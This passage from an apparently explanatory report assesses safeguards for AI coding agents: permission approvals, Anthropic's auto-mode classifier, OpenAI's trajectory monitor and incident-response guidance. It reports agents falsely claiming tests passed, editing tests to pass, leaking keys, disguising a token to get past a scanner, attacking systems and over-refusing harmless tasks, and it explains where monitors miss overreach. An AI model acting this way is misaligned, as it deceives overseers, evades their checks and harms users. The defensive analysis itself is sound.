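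The rules file made one agent, Codex CLI, perform worse. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks because one required protection against duplicate requests and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI followed the first, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete with all tests passing. Its own tests had passed, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. The scores of the other three agents in that part of the study changed by less than 2.5 points. Each combination ran only once, so Codex CLI might not interpret the rules this way again.

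An enforced limit doesn't reduce the number of tasks completed as long as it matches the task, but somebody has to work out beforehand which limit fits, and this is easy to get wrong. Dhuri accidentally left access keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four.

Operators can also make more actions reversible, for instance by keeping backups where the agent can't delete them. The trials above didn't test this, but the three-state model from the theory section suggests how much it could help. In that model's example, the agent had a 36% chance of taking an irreversible action within 1,000 steps. If backups made nine in ten such actions reversible, the risk would fall to about 5%. Some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a file, can't be reversed with backups.

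### How people answer approval requests

Asking users to approve each risky action should help prevent unintended ones, since users know what they wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. This alone doesn't show that they have stopped reading the requests, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

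A better test is to plant a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing approval requests with its own automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But any indifference this caused would have been there from the start of a session, so fatigue or habit better explains the decline during it.

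Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, so this rate isn't directly comparable to the rejection rate for individual commands. Still, users probably give more attention to a few requests at important points than to a request for every command. Many users have already reduced the number of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

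### Letting another model decide

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier, a second model, to permit or block the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip this check, since users can review the edits through version control. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. A fast first pass errs toward blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning rechecks whatever the first pass flagged.

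Anthropic published these error rates for the two passes together:

| Test set | Actions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Let the action through | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Let the action through | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overreach, but it is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

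Most blocks will still be false alarms when overreach is rare. If one action in 10,000 is out of scope, then among a million actions the classifier would block about 83 of the 100 out-of-scope ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. Each false alarm is a minor setback, because the agent gets the reason for the block and can try something else.

Retrying is itself risky, so Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The more persistent agent in the earlier model had a 51% chance of eventually taking an unintended action. Stopping it after three attempts lowers this to 14%, but stopping it after 20 lowers it only to 45%. The limit on consecutive blocks therefore probably accounts for most of the reduction in risk.

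Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands that the testers saw, probably because these were more obviously dangerous than real overreach. The testers caught only six of the commands that it allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Requiring approval for everything on top of an automatic check would add many interruptions and very little protection, at least with reviewers as inattentive as these.

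Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain the difference.

Results also depend heavily on the test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of auto mode in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, where it missed 81% of the risky actions. This doesn't contradict the 17%, because the classifier's trouble with consent should matter most when requests are ambiguous. But it suggests that an operator who gives vague instructions should expect much worse results.

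Auto mode mainly saves human time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends running auto mode in an isolated environment.

Checks at every step also slow an agent down. In *Spider-Sense*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the agent call for a check only when it senses a risk. They report 8.3% added delay, with fewer successful attacks and false alarms than the alternatives they tested, though much of that evidence comes from a benchmark they built themselves. Their approach also relies on the agent to notice the danger, so it is poorly suited to an agent that has wrongly judged an action safe.

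### Watching the whole run

The support agent published customers' addresses through three ordinary actions, and a check that judged each one separately would have approved them all. OpenAI also concluded that such checks can miss harmful sequences, after its long-running model disguised a login token to get past a scanner. In July 2026 it described a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is working around a restriction. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

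To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low severity. It didn't publish the number of cases, the share caught or the rate of false alarms. Even if the monitor had caught all of 20 serious cases, its true miss rate for such cases could be as high as 14%.

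The test cases also came from known failures, so the results provide little evidence about new kinds. Because the model's choices are random and OpenAI couldn't rebuild each environment exactly, the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. Some of the misses may have been minor mainly because of luck. In one, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out.

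OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The first version interrupted users too often. OpenAI has since adjusted it, but again gave no rates. Pausing for the user also brings back the problem of habitual approval, although an alert that appears once a day should get more attention than one that appears every minute.

When an agent delegates work, auto mode's classifier also checks the brief before the sub-agent starts, because the sub-agent will treat that brief as its user's request. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and adds a warning to the sub-agent's report if something looks wrong, but this review comes too late to prevent harm from irreversible actions.

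### Training the model

OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions, aiming to change the model's own tendencies. OpenAI says this kept the model aligned for longer, which fits the evidence that a long history that conflicts with an agent's instructions can pull the agent away from them. But OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures and introduced the training along with the monitor and other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the training contributed.

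Better memory wouldn't help an agent that remembers the rule and decides to break it, or one whose operator never stated the rule. For those cases, a promising approach is to train agents to stop and report when a task is impossible. OpenAI's July post doesn't describe any such training. In the model of a blocked agent, suppose training raised the example agent's chance of giving up after each failed attempt from 2% to 50%. Its chance of overstepping on an impossible task would fall from 34% to 2%, but its chance of finishing a task it could solve with 30% probability per attempt would also fall, from 93% to 46%. The training would therefore have to teach the agent to tell impossible tasks from difficult ones.

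Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their benchmark. They suspect it recognised features of a well-known test for injection attacks and responded as if it were under attack. If so, such refusals may be rarer in ordinary use.

### After an incident

The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover the process from preparation to reporting. According to the National Law Review's summary, they include least privilege, network access limited to an approved list, and controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. The agencies offer these practices as advice and present no trial showing that organisations that follow them have fewer or smaller incidents.

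Once an incident begins, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Operators should then revoke any credentials the agents reached, rebuild the systems involved, and look for anything an agent left behind that could restore its access. They should also preserve logs, including the tool calls the harness refused. Researchers would need the refused calls to estimate how persistently agents try again after a block.

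Shutting agents down helps little when the damage takes seconds, as it did at PocketOS. It could have helped far more against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI staff had traced suspicious activity to their message board about two weeks earlier. A shutdown also stops the agents' other work, much of which may be unrelated to the incident.

Before restarting, operators should verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Feeding the recorded actions to the new controls shows whether they would have blocked those actions. Rerunning the agent shows what it would do now, but it may avoid the harmful action by chance. If it repeats that action in 30% of reruns, there is a 17% chance that it won't do so in any of five reruns, and the operator could wrongly credit the new controls.

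For incidents during training, the agencies add that recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. They also advise having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family than the one involved. These checks would have addressed a weakness in the Hugging Face investigation, which relied on one of the attacking models to read most of the transcripts.

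In May, agencies from five countries issued similar advice, recommending that agents be introduced gradually, with monitoring and human oversight (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). Gradual introduction at least limits how many systems an untested agent can damage.

### The failing test again

The engineer with the failing invoice test could have used several of these safeguards. The table lists their likely effects on each thing that could go wrong. These effects are inferences from how the safeguards work, because nobody has tested them on this case.

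| What the agent does | Token limited to the invoice code | Plan fixed in advance | Automatic check on each action | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets the shared database | Stops it | Stops it unless the plan includes a reset | Probably stops it | Only with a recent backup |
| Edits the test to skip the missing record | No effect | Stops it unless the plan allows edits to tests | No effect if project edits skip the check | Yes |
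| Changes the release settings | Stops it | Stops it unless the plan includes the change | Probably stops it | Yes, if nothing has gone out |
| Runs a planted script that sends away the token | Limits what a thief can do | Stops it | Probably stops it | No, but the team can revoke the token |
| Publishes the release | Stops it | Stops it unless the planner takes the remark about releasing as an order | May take the remark as permission | Only partly |
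| Gets the rounding wrong | No effect | No effect | No effect | Yes, if someone notices |

The limited token gives the most protection for the least effort. It blocks the database reset, whatever leads the agent to attempt it. A monitor that reads the whole run might catch the same actions, but probably only as they happen.

The limited token doesn't prevent the edited test or the wrong rounding, because the engineer asked the agent to edit the project's files. To catch them, she needs a check on the result that the agent can't change, such as a second set of tests stored elsewhere. Dhuri's hidden tests worked this way and exposed failures that Codex CLI's own passing tests had missed.

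With the limited token, a well-behaved agent would fix the rounding, find that it can't restore the missing record, and report this to the engineer. The test would still fail, and she would have to ask the team that owns the database for help. The afternoon release might slip, which would do some harm, but much less than losing a week of another team's data.
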